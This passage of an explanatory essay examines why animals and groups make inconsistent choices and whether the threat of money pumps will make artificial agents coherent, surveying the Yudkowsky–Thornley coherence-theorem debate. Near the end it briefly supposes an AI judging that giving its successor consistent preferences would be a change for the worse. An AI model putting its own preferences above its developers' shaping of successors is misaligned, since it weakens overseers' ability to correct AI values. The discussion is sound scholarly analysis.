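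Nicolis and colleagues considered a menu of three in which one option is slightly better than the other two, which are equal. When the flow is weak, 36% of the group commits to the best option and 32% to each of the others. When the flow is strong enough, 96% can commit to the best option, but one of the others can win instead. They therefore scored a group by multiplying the number of individuals that join the best option when it wins by how often it wins. In 5,000 simulated runs for each setting, this product peaked near the critical flow.

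A group can therefore do worse when its choice gets easier. A flow just above the critical point for four options is far above the critical point for two, so a group that chooses well from four may settle on the worse of two because of an early chance event. Nicolis and colleagues consider this the proper sense in which such a group is irrational. They also contrast their model with an earlier model of human choice, in which violations of IIA occur only if the chooser compares options with one another. In a later review, Sumpter, Zabzina and Nicolis (2012) list "irrelevant alternatives change preferences" among the predictions of models in which individuals copy each other.

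The general pattern does not depend on the exact formula. Nicolis and Deneubourg (1999), in *Emerging patterns and food recruitment in ants*, showed that for any number of food sources, a colony can switch between patterns of use without any ant changing its behaviour. *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)* (2012) uses a different response rule, based on the difference in ant numbers between two branches relative to their total, and the even split again becomes unstable at a critical flow. In *Model of the best-of-N nest-site selection process in honeybees* (2016), a simulated swarm with too many equally good sites cannot settle on any of them.

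### Does feedback explain the slime moulds and the ants?

Slime moulds changed their preferences when an experimenter added a poor food, whereas ant colonies were unaffected by decoys. Nicolis and colleagues attribute the difference to the strength of the feedback. They assign slime moulds a high value of *m* because the mould's tubes widen quickly towards food and it usually settles on one of several identical sources. Ants that lead nestmates one at a time recruit in proportion to their numbers, which roughly corresponds to an *m* of 1. At that value, an even split between equal options is stable at any flow, and when one option is better, the only outcome gives it the largest share.

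Setting *m* to 1 doesn't quite restore the constant-ratio rule. At the same flow as in the table, an option with a 2% advantage has 1.05 times the commitment of its rival on a menu of two and 1.04 times on a menu of three, a difference too small for any experiment to detect. For an option twice as good as the others, adding the third option lowers the ratio from 5.7 to 4.7. Weak feedback makes choice nearly consistent when the options are close in quality, as the two main nests in the decoy experiment with colonies seem to have been.

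There are reasons to doubt that this is what protects the colonies. With an *m* of 1, the model leaves ants spread over all the nests, but real colonies usually move into one. The switch to carrying at the quorum is also a strong, threshold-like feedback. Nicolis and colleagues acknowledge that their formula simplifies what happens in these ants. A race to the quorum explains both the unanimous moves and the lack of a decoy effect, provided that recruitment to one nest does little to slow recruitment to another before the quorum. This may not hold in a small colony, because a scout busy at one nest is not available to the others.

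The equations also describe averages, which can mislead in small groups. *How many more is different?* (2025) discusses a model by Hans Föllmer and Alan Kirman in which ants use two identical paths, and each ant sometimes switches spontaneously and sometimes follows an ant it meets from the other path. Recruitment is only proportional, as with an *m* of 1. Yet a small colony concentrates on one path for a while and then on the other, and only a large one uses both steadily. The behaviour changes when the number of ants roughly equals the rate of meetings divided by the rate of spontaneous switching. If meetings are 200 times as frequent as spontaneous switches, a colony of 80 would be well inside the range where chance produces a temporary consensus. An equation for the average doesn't show this change, because it has the same number of stable solutions at every colony size.

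The feedback account has a different weakness for slime moulds. Discover reports that the two original foods were about equally popular until the experimenters added the poor one. In the model, options compete only through their quality and the commitment to them, so if two are equally good, a third affects them equally and cannot push the group towards either. The model could still produce the shift if the slime moulds slightly preferred the food that gained, and strong feedback had hidden this preference by locking many of them onto the other food by chance. Scientific American reports that they already preferred the food that gained, which fits the model better.

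An experiment with two opposite decoys, each resembling but inferior to a different one of the original foods, could separate this account from a true decoy effect. If the third food works by weakening the feedback, the same original food should gain with either decoy. If the slime mould is responding to the decoy's inferiority to one particular food, switching decoys should reverse the shift. Edwards and Pratt used such a pair on ants, but the slime moulds were tested with only one decoy.

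In a later study of slime moulds, *Symmetry Restoring Bifurcation in Collective Decision-Making*, Zabzina, Dussutour and colleagues (2014) added a negative feedback that regulates the flow towards the feeding sites. Their model has a second critical size, above which the system goes back to using all options evenly, and it is consistent with data from three strains of *Physarum*. If the model is right, a larger slime mould is not always more committed to one site than a smaller one. The strains chose between only two sites, however, so these data do not test the central claim about adding options.

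### Dividing by the total

The third mechanism is normalisation, which Cohen and colleagues used to explain their worms' choices. A standard model, divisive normalisation, divides each option's value by a constant plus the sum of the values of all the options on the menu. The agent then chooses based on these normalised values, with some random noise.

Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 8, and the constant is 1. With only A and B on the menu, the total is 19, so their normalised values are 0.526 and 0.421. Adding C, worth 6, raises the total to 25 and lowers those values to 0.400 and 0.320. The difference between A and B shrinks from 0.105 to 0.080, while the noise stays the same size. With logistic noise of scale 0.05, the odds of choosing A over B are e raised to the difference divided by 0.05, so they fall from about 8.2 to 1 to about 5 to 1.

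| Menu | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 89 | 11 | |
| A, B and C | 80 | 16 | 3 |

If the same noise rule applies to three options, B's share rises from 11% to 16% in this example, so normalisation breaks regularity too. The extra option makes the agent worse at telling the other two apart, so it chooses the worse of them more often. A better third option would change the odds between the other two more, but would also be chosen more often itself.

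Dividing every option's value by the same total, however, cannot change their order. The agent still favours A over B on every menu, and its choices between pairs satisfy even strong stochastic transitivity. The order can reverse only if an added option suppresses the responses to some options more than others. Suppose that A and B activate separate neurons, so each value is divided only by itself plus 1. A's response is then 10/11, or 0.91, and B's is 8/9, or 0.89. If C also activates A's neuron, A's response falls to 10/17, or 0.59, while B's is unchanged, so the agent now favours B.

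Unequal suppression can also create a cycle. Suppose three smells attract an animal with strengths of 10, 8 and 6 on their own, and the weakest halves the response to the strongest. The animal then prefers the first to the second (10 to 8), the second to the third (8 to 6), and the third to the first (6 to 5). The cycle among smells in nematode worms has this structure, because diacetyl suppresses the worms' attraction to trimethylthiazole.

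### Which mechanism fits which data

The table covers a single agent or group whose condition does not change between menus. For feedback, it assumes that the group starts uncommitted.

| Mechanism | Constant-ratio rule | Regularity | Weak stochastic transitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race with constant acceptance rates | holds | holds | holds |
| Race with other waiting times | can fail | holds | can fail |
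| Strong positive feedback | can fail | can fail | should hold |
| Division by a shared total | fails unless options are equal | can fail | holds |
| Unequal suppression | can fail | can fail | can fail |

The regularity column is the most useful, because a violation rules out every race in which the options do not affect one another. Slime moulds and worms both violated regularity. For the worms, unequal suppression is well supported, since experimenters saw one smell weaken a neuron's response to another and changed the worms' choices by altering those neurons. No comparable intervention has tested the feedback account of slime moulds. Nicolis and colleagues proposed that account after the decoy result was known, and one of them, Tanya Latty, had run the decoy experiment.

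Ant colonies' decision times and resistance to decoys are the best evidence for a race mechanism, but neither establishes that acceptance rates are constant.

These mechanisms explain the foraging animals' choices less well. In one of the bumblebee experiments, a decoy with weak nectar shifted choices from the best flower towards the middle one, as a shared total predicts. In the hummingbirds, the decoy strengthened the preference for the more popular flower over the other, which is the opposite of what a shared total predicts. The grey jays violated strong stochastic transitivity, which rules out both a shared total and a race with constant rates.

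The feedback model's distinctive prediction is that the effect of menu size depends on group size. A group that commits firmly to one of two options should spread itself over four, and a larger group should commit again, up to the size at which Zabzina and colleagues expect the even split to return. To test this, an experimenter would offer both menus to colonies or slime moulds of several sizes and record how each whole group divides as well as which option comes first.

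## Whether natural selection favours consistent choice

If inconsistent choices leave an animal with fewer offspring, natural selection should eliminate the mechanisms that produce such choices. Biologists have found mathematically that consistency is best under one simple assumption, but that assumption often fails for an animal whose options today affect what it can expect tomorrow.

### When consistency pays

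If each option adds a fixed amount to an animal's fitness, whatever else is available, the best policy is to take the option that adds the most. This policy ranks all the options on one scale, so the animal's choices satisfy both transitivity and IIA.

*A simple toy coherence theorem*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, considers an agent that moves through a series of states to a final one, where only the final state has value. It shows that if an optimal policy sometimes reveals a preference for X over Y and sometimes for Y over X, the two must be equally valuable. A cycle among options of unequal value therefore always loses value. For example, if A, B and C are worth 10, 9 and 8, an animal that chooses A over B, B over C and C over A loses two units each time it chooses C over A.

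Male fruit flies seem to choose as this argument predicts. *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017) reports that males' choices among genetically uniform lines of females were transitive, and that these choices let males produce more offspring. The argument's assumption is plausible here, because the number of offspring a male can have with one female probably doesn't depend much on which other female he could have courted.

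The standard model of foraging makes a similar assumption. *Foraging Theory* (Stephens, 1988) lists its premises: a forager meets prey one at a time and at random, and each type of prey has a fixed energy value, handling time and encounter rate. The forager maximises its long-term rate of energy intake. *Rate currencies and the foraging starling* (Bateson and Kacelnik, 1996) explains that it does so because this minimises the opportunities it loses while it is busy. Since encounter rates are fixed, the prey in front of the forager does not help it predict what it will meet next. But real food comes in patches and seasons, so what an animal can see now is often a good guide to what will be there in an hour.

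### An unchosen option can still matter

An animal may benefit from an option it doesn't take, as long as the option will still be available later. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Violations of transitivity under fitness maximization*, showed that such an option can act as insurance against a run of bad luck, and that a fitness-maximising animal can therefore choose intransitively. Trimmer (2013), in *Optimal behaviour can violate the principle of regularity*, used models of an animal with fluctuating energy reserves to show that the best choices can also violate regularity.

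In an invented example, an animal has to survive for two days. A small meal on the first day is enough for both days. If it finds nothing on the first day, it needs a large meal on the second or it starves.

| Option | Food | Chance that a predator kills the animal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | small meal, found 80% of the time | 0% |
| B | small meal, always found | 10% |
| C | large meal, always found | 30% |

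When only A and B are available, the animal survives 80% of the time if it starts with A and 90% if it starts with B, so it should take B. Suppose that C is also available on both days. An animal that tries A and finds nothing can turn to C on the second day, which gives it a 70% chance of surviving. Its overall chance with A rises to 80% + (20% × 70%), or 94%, while B still gives 90%. It should now take A, although neither A nor B has changed and the animal uses C only if A fails. An experimenter who recorded first choices would see A's share rise from 0% to 100% when C was added.

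In Trimmer's models, the same reversal appears when an animal has intermediate energy reserves. A well-fed animal can take the safest option regardless of the other options, and a starving one has to take whichever option offers enough food.

The example also produces a cycle if C's risk falls to 8%. C then beats B by 92% to 90%, and B still beats A by 90% to 80% when C is absent. But A beats C by 98.4% to 92%, because an animal that gets nothing from A can still choose C.

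These effects require C to still be available on the second day. If the second day's options were unrelated to the first day's, seeing C on the first day would not make A any safer. Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues therefore argue in *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments* that these effects depend on autocorrelation, the tendency of conditions to resemble those of the recent past. They reject an earlier model in which irregular choosers outcompeted consistent ones without autocorrelation, because it left out the best rule, which lets an animal's choice depend on its reserves.

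### When the menu is a forecast

Natural selection can favour inconsistent choice even when an animal's reserves do not change. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, showed that an animal can violate both transitivity and IIA while simply maximising its rate of food gain. According to a University of Bristol statement, this result assumes that the current options indicate which options are likely in the near future, and that at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle from the others.

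The following illustration simplifies the idea. McNamara and colleagues work with the chances that each food will appear or disappear, whereas here the forecast is just assumed. Suppose an option yields energy *e* and takes time *h* to handle, and the animal expects to gain energy at a rate *g* afterwards. Over a long period *T*, it will collect

*e* + *g*(*T* − *h*) = *gT* + (*e* − *gh*).

The term *gT* is the same for every option on the menu, so the animal should take the option with the largest *e* − *gh*. Here *gh* is what the animal could have gained elsewhere in the time it spends handling the food.

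Suppose A supplies 10 units of energy in 10 units of time, B supplies 4 units in 2, and C supplies 7 units in 5.5. The table gives the value of *e* − *gh* for each option when the menu signals the rate to expect.

| Menu | *g* | A | B | C | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 0.5 | 5 | 3 | | A |
| B and C | 1 | | 2 | 1.5 | B |
| A and C | 0.8 | 2 | | 2.6 | C |
| A, B and C | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | B |

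The best choices from pairs form a cycle. They also violate IIA, because adding C to the pair of A and B changes the best choice from A to B. B goes from never being the best choice to always being the best, which violates regularity.

A is large and slow to handle, so it suits an animal that expects little other food, while B is small and quick to handle, so it suits one that expects plenty. With all three on the menu, A is best if *g* is below about 0.67, B is best if *g* is above about 0.86, and C is best in between. If every menu signalled the same rate *g*, each option would have one value and the choices would be consistent. They would also be consistent if all the foods took equally long to handle, because the animal would subtract the same amount from each and should always take the one with the most energy.

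An animal that stuck to one ranking would get less food in this world. If the four menus are equally common, the best fixed ranking is C over A over B. An animal using it picks the wrong food from two of the menus and loses 0.5 units each time. A mutant that followed the forecast would therefore get an average of 0.25 units more per choice. If that extra food means more offspring, selection favours the cycle.

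*The behavioural ecology of irrational behaviours* (Huneman and Martens, 2017) discusses a version in which the forecast of later options depends on how long each food lasts. A supplies 20 units of energy in 20 units of time, B supplies 8 in 5, and C supplies 18 in 10. A and C disappear almost at once, B remains available if it was there at the start, and a food that was missing at the start never appears. Over 20 units of time, an animal with A and B available can get 20 units of energy from A or 32 by taking B four times, so it should take B. With B and C, it should take C and then B twice, for a total of 34. With A and C, it should take A, because C supplies only 18 and no food is left afterwards. The animal should therefore choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. With all three available, it should take C first, even though it should take A when only A and C are available.

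### Whether these are violations at all

Some readers of these models deny that the animal has broken any axiom. In Nature News' *Why 'irrational' choices can be rational* (2014), the economist Herbert Gintis objects that there are more than three options and that the modeller has miscounted them. Huneman and Martens make the same reply in detail. In their example, the label C covers two outcomes: C followed by nothing, and C followed by two helpings of B. The animal has a consistent ranking of four outcomes, worth 34, 32, 20 and 18 units, and takes the best one it can reach from each menu.

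They compare this with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A distant acquaintance invites you to tea, and you would rather go than stay at home. He then offers you cocaine as well, and you decide to stay at home. The extra option reverses your choice between the other two, but only because you learn something about your host from it. Tea with a respectable acquaintance and tea with a cocaine user are different options, and you can rank both consistently against staying at home.

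The forum post *The non-Independence of superficially-Irrelevant Alternatives*, which discusses the model by McNamara and colleagues, points out that preferring A to B when you expect more B later does not entail preferring A to B in all circumstances. Fawcett and colleagues add that the axioms apply to one-off choices, which can include a single choice among rules for a whole lifetime. An animal that follows the best lifetime rule can therefore satisfy the axioms at that level while breaking them from one meal to the next.

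The reply is correct within limits, but it makes the claim that an animal has a consistent ranking impossible to refute from its choices. Three options give four menus of two or more, and an animal that always makes the same choice from the same menu can choose in 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 ways. There are only six strict rankings, so 18 of the 24 patterns would normally refute the claim. But if an option counts as a different one whenever the rest of the menu changes, so that "A when C is present" differs from "A when C is absent", no option appears on two menus. No choice can then contradict another, and all 24 patterns are consistent with a ranking.

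Even if we allow only the distinctions that affect how much food the animal gets, we may not rule out any pattern of choice. In the intake-rate example, either food in a pair can be the better one, depending on *g*, and any of the three foods can be best on the full menu. A biologist who can assume any value of *g* for each menu can therefore explain all 24 patterns as rate maximisation.

Independent evidence about *g* makes the claim testable again. If the animal has learned that food will arrive at a rate of 0.5 after every menu, the model predicts only one ranking, A over C over B. If the animal's choices still cycle, they do not maximise its rate of intake under those conditions. Even when the finer description is right, it makes past choices less useful for predicting future ones, as it did for the ant colonies that remembered a site.

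### Good rules in the wrong place

Huneman and Martens sort the evolutionary explanations by what selection acted on. Selection may favour the inconsistent choices themselves, as the forecast model suggests when its options are not redescribed, or it may favour a rule for other reasons, with inconsistent choices as a by-product. They set aside cases in which selection never produced a good chooser. The animal's development may be unable to build the best rule, or the fittest type may be unable to take over because it carries two different versions of a gene and so does not breed true.

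Their other candidate for direct selection comes from the philosopher Samir Okasha and concerns risk. A forager can have 5 units of food for certain, or an even chance of 9 or 1. Suppose that the number of offspring is proportional to food and that everyone who gambles gets the same result, as they would if it depended on the weather. Over one good generation and one bad one, a lineage of gamblers multiplies by 9 × 1 = 9, while a lineage that plays safe multiplies by 5 × 5 = 25. The cautious lineage grows more, although both options provide the same amount of food on average.

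When some luck affects the whole population and some affects individuals separately, the measure that selection maximises may not be an expected utility over outcomes. Choices that maximise it may then violate the independence axiom for lotteries, which is separate from IIA. As long as each gamble has a fixed long-run growth rate, an animal can still satisfy both transitivity and IIA by ranking gambles by that rate. Okasha's example is therefore not evidence that selection favours cycles or decoy effects.

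Inconsistent choices are probably more often by-products of evolved rules. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, point out that several rules may perform well in the environment where they evolved, yet some may perform very badly in a new one, such as a laboratory. How consistent a rule looks in the new environment would not have affected whether it was selected. A rule may also persist because it saves energy. If a quick rule saves an animal 1% of its energy overall, it is worth having even if it makes a mistake on one choice in 20 and each mistake loses 10% of the value of that choice, because the average loss is then only 0.5%.

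European starlings follow a choice rule that loses them food in the laboratory, though this loss is not a breach of transitivity or IIA. In *Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015), the birds chose between two options that delivered food with different probabilities after a delay. They preferred an option that signalled early whether food was coming, even when it delivered food less often. They could not act on the signal, so they got less food. In the wild, a predator that learns early that its prey will escape can abandon the chase and start another, so the same preference would increase its intake. The timing of the signal supports this explanation, because the birds strongly preferred the worse option when the signal came just after their choice but not when it came just before the outcome.

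An explanation like this is much easier to propose than to test. Huneman and Martens mention an experiment in which hummingbirds offered two kinds of flower preferred the one whose nectar varied less, but when offered three kinds preferred the one with intermediate variability. One suggestion is that the birds' ancestors only ever chose between two options, so they never evolved a way to handle three. That seems unlikely for a bird that feeds in meadows. Huneman and Martens warn that someone who can choose which past environments mattered, and by how much, can justify almost any behaviour.

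### Choosing well with a noisy brain

Another group of explanations is based on errors the chooser makes when calculating values. An agent that makes such errors can learn something from a decoy, which would be of no use to an agent that could calculate every value exactly.

*Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) develops this idea for people choosing among gambles. In an experiment by Douglas Wedell, one gamble gave an 83% chance of $12 and another a 67% chance of $15, so both were worth about $10 on average. People saw these two gambles once with a decoy that had a lower chance and a smaller prize than the first (78% chance of $10), and once with a decoy that was worse than the second in the same ways (62% chance of $13). About 20% of the time, they switched between the two gambles, each time choosing the one that beat the decoy.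 They switched in the opposite direction less often, so random variation does not explain the whole effect.

Howes and colleagues model a chooser with two imperfect sources of information. It estimates, with some error, each gamble's value by multiplying the chance of winning by the prize. Separately, it notes which gamble has the higher chance and which has the bigger prize. It then picks the gamble with the highest expected value given both.

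A decoy is informative to a chooser that cannot see the options' exact values. Suppose options A, B and D have values drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In an extreme case, the chooser cannot calculate at all and can tell only that B is better than D, the decoy. B's expected value is then 2/3, while A's is still 1/2, so B is the better bet. If the chooser could instead tell only that A was better than D, A would be the better bet. A chooser that could see the exact values would ignore the comparison with D.

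As this explanation predicts, the simulations produce no reversals without calculation noise and more reversals as noise increases. When calculation is noisy, a chooser that uses both sources earns more than one that only calculates. The model also reproduces Wedell's control condition, in which the decoy had a smaller prize than both gambles and did not favour either. The model's fit is less impressive than its explanation, because Howes and colleagues adjusted three parameters to match the data. When they fitted only the opposite switches, the model predicted larger decoy effects than people showed.

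In Wedell's experiment the inference was misleading, because he had placed the decoys deliberately. But people lost almost no money by it, since the two main gambles were worth about the same. On this account, their preferences also stayed constant, because they always wanted more money and the decoy changed only their estimate of which gamble would provide it. This resembles the Sen example, except that here the menu gives information about the options themselves.

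Noise can also make a procedure that produces cycles worthwhile. Konstantinos Tsetsos and colleagues argued in 2016 that people compare options one attribute at a time and give less weight to the lower score on each. Suppose one option scores 4 and 3 on two attributes, for a total of 7, and its rival scores 3 and 2, for a total of 5. If the chooser halves the lower score on each attribute, the totals become 7 and 2.5. The wider gap makes errors that arise after the scores are added less likely to reverse the decision.

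Now take three options that each score 6 in total.

| Option | First attribute | Second attribute | Third attribute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A beats B on two attributes out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. When the procedure halves the losing scores, the winner of each comparison totals 5.5 and the loser 4.5, so the choices form a cycle. This does not harm the chooser, because the options are equally good. The procedure can also pick the worse of two options if that option wins narrowly on most attributes and loses badly on one. Whether the procedure benefits the chooser overall depends on how often such pairs occur and how large the later errors are.

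If people discount losing scores to protect themselves against noise, those with noisier decisions should discount them more heavily. *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice* reports this pattern in 144 people, with a correlation above 0.43. A correlation cannot show that the discounting is a response to the noise, but the experimenters checked with simulated data that their model-fitting method had not created the pattern. By contrast, *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* argues that people fail to allow for the noise in their own thinking. However, an agent could use a suitable procedure without knowing how noisy it is, because evolution or practice could have tuned the procedure.

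Something similar may be true of division by a shared total. *Degenerate boundaries for multiple-alternative decisions* considers an agent that gathers evidence about which of several options is correct. The agent's degrees of belief must add up to one, so adding a third possibility lowers its belief in the other two. Probability theory requires the agent to divide by the total in this case, and the violations of IIA and regularity result from that division.

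### Looking for the effect in animals

All of these models show that inconsistent choice can be the best policy, but they do not show that this explains any particular animal's choices. The results of experiments with decoys only partly fit the models.

In the slime mould experiment, adding a poor food in the dark shifted choices from rich food in the light towards medium food in the dark. The poor food could hardly have been a useful fallback, because the medium food was just as dark and more nourishing. Starved slime moulds are more willing to enter the light for the richest food, so if the poor food signalled that the surroundings were poor, it should, if anything, have shifted choices the other way.

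The intake-rate model fits the hummingbirds better. When Bateson and her colleagues added a poor flower, the birds shifted towards the flower with the most nectar, which presumably takes longest to drink. The model predicts a shift in this direction if the poor flower lowered the intake rate the birds expected. But hunger could also explain the shift, as Schuck-Paim and colleagues pointed out after their experiment with starlings.

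Fawcett and colleagues suggest comparing species. If these effects are adaptations to a changing food supply, they should be stronger in animals that eat fruit or nectar, which come in short-lived clumps, than in grazers. They also propose breeding fruit flies or worms for many generations in environments that change at different speeds, to see whether different patterns of choice evolve.

Training individual animals would be quicker. Tanya Latty, who ran the slime mould experiment, suggested in Nature News that animals could learn to forage for items with different chances of disappearing and reappearing. An experimenter could give two groups the same foods and the same average intake, but make the menu predict the later supply of food for only one group. If the animals learn this relationship, only that group should start choosing inconsistently. If both groups become inconsistent to the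 same extent, the animals may have an inherited tendency to use every menu to predict supply, or there may be another cause, such as interference between smells.

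## Whether the threat of exploitation makes artificial agents consistent

Natural selection does not always penalise animals that violate transitivity or IIA. Some AI researchers nevertheless expect capable artificial agents to choose consistently, because they think an inconsistent agent will waste its resources or lose them to others. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2007, and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

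Omohundro imagined someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and who therefore keeps paying for taxis. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy, such as staying put, does strictly better. According to this argument, capable agents avoid dominated strategies, and an agent that avoids all of them will behave as if it maximised expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. A fair coin toss that gains 10 units of utility on heads and loses 4 on tails has an expected utility of 3.

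An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose out even when nobody is exploiting it. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. If he pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one life, but turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three, he could save more lives by moving the money. Once he can't save more lives this way, his spending fits a single price per life, even if he has never thought of that price, apart from complications with large or indivisible purchases.

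### Charging an agent for going in a circle

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny to swap what it has for something it prefers. It starts with A.

| Offer | Agent then holds | Total paid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C in exchange for A | C | 1 penny |
| B in exchange for C | B | 2 pennies |
| A in exchange for B | A | 3 pennies |

The agent has its original good back and is three pennies poorer, and the seller can start again.

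An agent that knows in advance about all three offers can avoid this by working backwards. If it buys B, it will go on to buy A, which it likes less than C. So it buys C and stops there, having paid one penny for a swap it wanted.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, accepts that foresight stops the standard pump but argues that it does not stop every pump. The following sequence exploits an agent that plans ahead and prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The agent can first pay a penny for A and stop, or go on. If it goes on, it can take B for free and stop, or go on again to a free choice between A and C. It knows that it would choose C at the end, so it would take B at the middle step. It therefore expects going on at the start to lead to B, and pays a penny for A instead. But it could have had A for free by going on twice and then choosing A.

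The stochastic conditions used in animal experiments do not protect an agent from a money pump. Suppose an agent chooses A over B 60% of the time, obeys the constant-ratio rule, and is repeatedly offered the chance to swap whichever good it holds for the other for one penny. If the penny is too small to affect its choices, the agent will hold A 60% of the time and accept 40% of the offers made then, and hold B 40% of the time and accept 60% of the offers made then. It therefore pays at 48% of all offers even though its choice percentages are consistent, and it would be safer if it were reluctant to swap.

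### Charging an agent when the menu changes

A seller who controls the menu can exploit an agent that violates IIA in a similar way. Suppose the agent takes A from a menu of A and B, but takes B when C is also available. It starts with B and can always keep what it has. As before, it will pay a penny for a swap it likes.

| Menu | Agent's choice | Total paid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | swaps B for A | 1 penny |
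| A, B and C | swaps A for B | 2 pennies |

The seller then removes C and repeats the process. The agent never takes C, so the seller can use the same C every time.

This pump is easier to avoid than the pump for a cycle. An agent that foresees the second swap will keep B, because the two swaps would return it to B two pennies poorer. The pump also requires that the agent can swap back, and an animal that has eaten its choice has nothing left to exchange when the menu changes.

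In the forecast models of foraging, the arrival of C is evidence about future food, so changing its choice can be the right response for the animal. A seller could still profit by displaying C to create a false forecast. But the agent would lose because of a false belief, and an agent with perfectly consistent preferences can lose in the same way.

### Is there a theorem?

Yudkowsky wrote that a large family of "coherence theorems" supports expected utility. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that no theorem leads from avoiding dominated strategies to maximising expected utility. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent's preferences fit expected utility if and only if they satisfy four axioms: completeness, transitivity, independence for lotteries, and continuity. (Continuity means that if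 an agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, but not when it is very low.) This theorem does not concern dominated strategies. The complete class theorem does, but it assumes completeness and transitivity.

Money-pump arguments are meant to supply the missing step. Thornley objects that they are not theorems, because they rely on assumptions about how the agent behaves. He focuses on completeness, which rules out incomparable options. An agent that finds a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album incomparable may be unable to choose between them, even when a dollar is added to the egg. An agent that was exactly indifferent would then take the egg and the dollar. An experimenter could use this difference to tell indifference from incomparability.

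Suppose the agent trades the egg for the album, and then the album for the egg minus a dollar. It had no preference against either trade, yet it has lost a dollar. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it earlier turned down. The agent turned down the egg when it took the album, so it refuses the egg minus a dollar and keeps the album. This does not go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album.

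The policy could cause trouble only if it ruled out something the agent preferred to what was left. Suppose the agent turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The policy rules out B because B is worse than A, but the agent prefers B to C. If its strict preferences are transitive, C is also worse than A, so an agent that knew which choices were coming would have taken A. The policy therefore doesn't cause trouble for an agent that has transitive strict preferences, knows the offers in advance and can plan ahead.

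An agent that follows this policy can look inconsistent to an observer. It may take either the album or the reduced egg if that is the first choice it faces, but it takes only the album if it has already turned down the full egg. An agent can therefore avoid losses without always choosing the same way from the same menu.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that an agent with cyclic preferences would pay a penny at each step of the cycle. If an agent could not compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped to complete a cycle, since the agent would have no reason to object. He claimed that this argument, combined with the complete class theorem, gave at least one coherence theorem. Thornley replied that the penny argument rules out cycles but does not establish transitivity. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but has no preference between A and C, has intransitive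 preferences without a cycle. *The Extended Money Pump Argument* (Mongin 2012) had made the same point about the classic pump.

Other commenters argued that an agent indifferent between A and C can still be exploited. It will pay a dollar to go from C to B and another to go from B to A, then accept a dollar to go back to C, so it loses a dollar overall. Thornley accepted this argument for indifference but not for incomparability. If A and C are incomparable, the agent might choose C over A and then pay two pennies to get to A by way of B. But if it knows the offers in advance, it can see that its first choice is between A and A minus two pennies, so it takes A.

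Yudkowsky asked for an example of a powerful agent that is incoherent but not dominated, and said that pointing to agents without preferences was like pointing to a rock. Thornley described an agent with a particular set of incomparable options, but not a working system. Another commenter wanted to see a highly intelligent, economically useful system with incomplete preferences. Thornley is right that avoiding losses does not logically require complete preferences, but this does not settle what capable systems will be like in practice. He thought that people who build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding it precisely, could well get something close to an expected utility maximiser. He was mainly disputing the claim that an agent built differently would later turn into one.

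### Would an inconsistent agent want to change?

The AI researcher Katja Grace asked why an inconsistent agent should give more weight to the penny it lost than to the swaps it liked, and so regard the loss as a reason to reform. She considered an agent that is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It can trade $2 for an apple and the apple for $1, and be content with both trades. By repeating trades like these in either direction, it can reach any combination of money and apples, so it is implicitly indifferent among all of them. It could then judge that becoming more consistent would be an improvement, but it could equally judge that becoming less consistent would be.

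Grace noted that slightly inconsistent people do not regard everything as equally good, and that they seem to become more consistent over time. She asked for an account of the practical pressures behind this that would also apply to AI. Part of the answer may be that an inconsistency need not spread to every comparison. An agent with a cycle among three goods can still firmly prefer A to A minus three pennies. That preference gives it a reason to avoid the money pump, but it can do so by refusing the last swap, without changing its cyclic preferences.

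Bales (2023) points out in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that an agent with cyclic preferences can see repairing the cycle as harmful. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is training a successor. To give the successor a consistent ranking, the AI must leave out one of its own preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to replace C with A, which the original AI considers a change for the worse.

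Developers and customers can still push an AI towards consistency, whatever the AI prefers. Bales accepts that such pressure exists but doubts that it will remove every inconsistency. Companies face fierce competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce a cycle, as Anna, Ben and Carla's votes did. Either rivals rarely exploit such cycles or majority voting has advantages that outweigh the losses.

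An agent gains nothing from being immune to a money pump that nobody will ever use. An exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them and have the right goods to offer. Most people who lose money to others also lose it through fraud, threats or ignorance of the market, which consistent preferences do not prevent. A developer who puts effort into removing preference cycles cannot put the same effort into, say, improving the AI's understanding of finance. Exact expected utility maximisation is also computationally intractable when the agent distinguishes many possible states of the world. Yudkowsky acknowledges that perfect coherence usually takes too many resources, but suggests that a powerful AI's remaining inconsistencies might be too subtle for people to notice.

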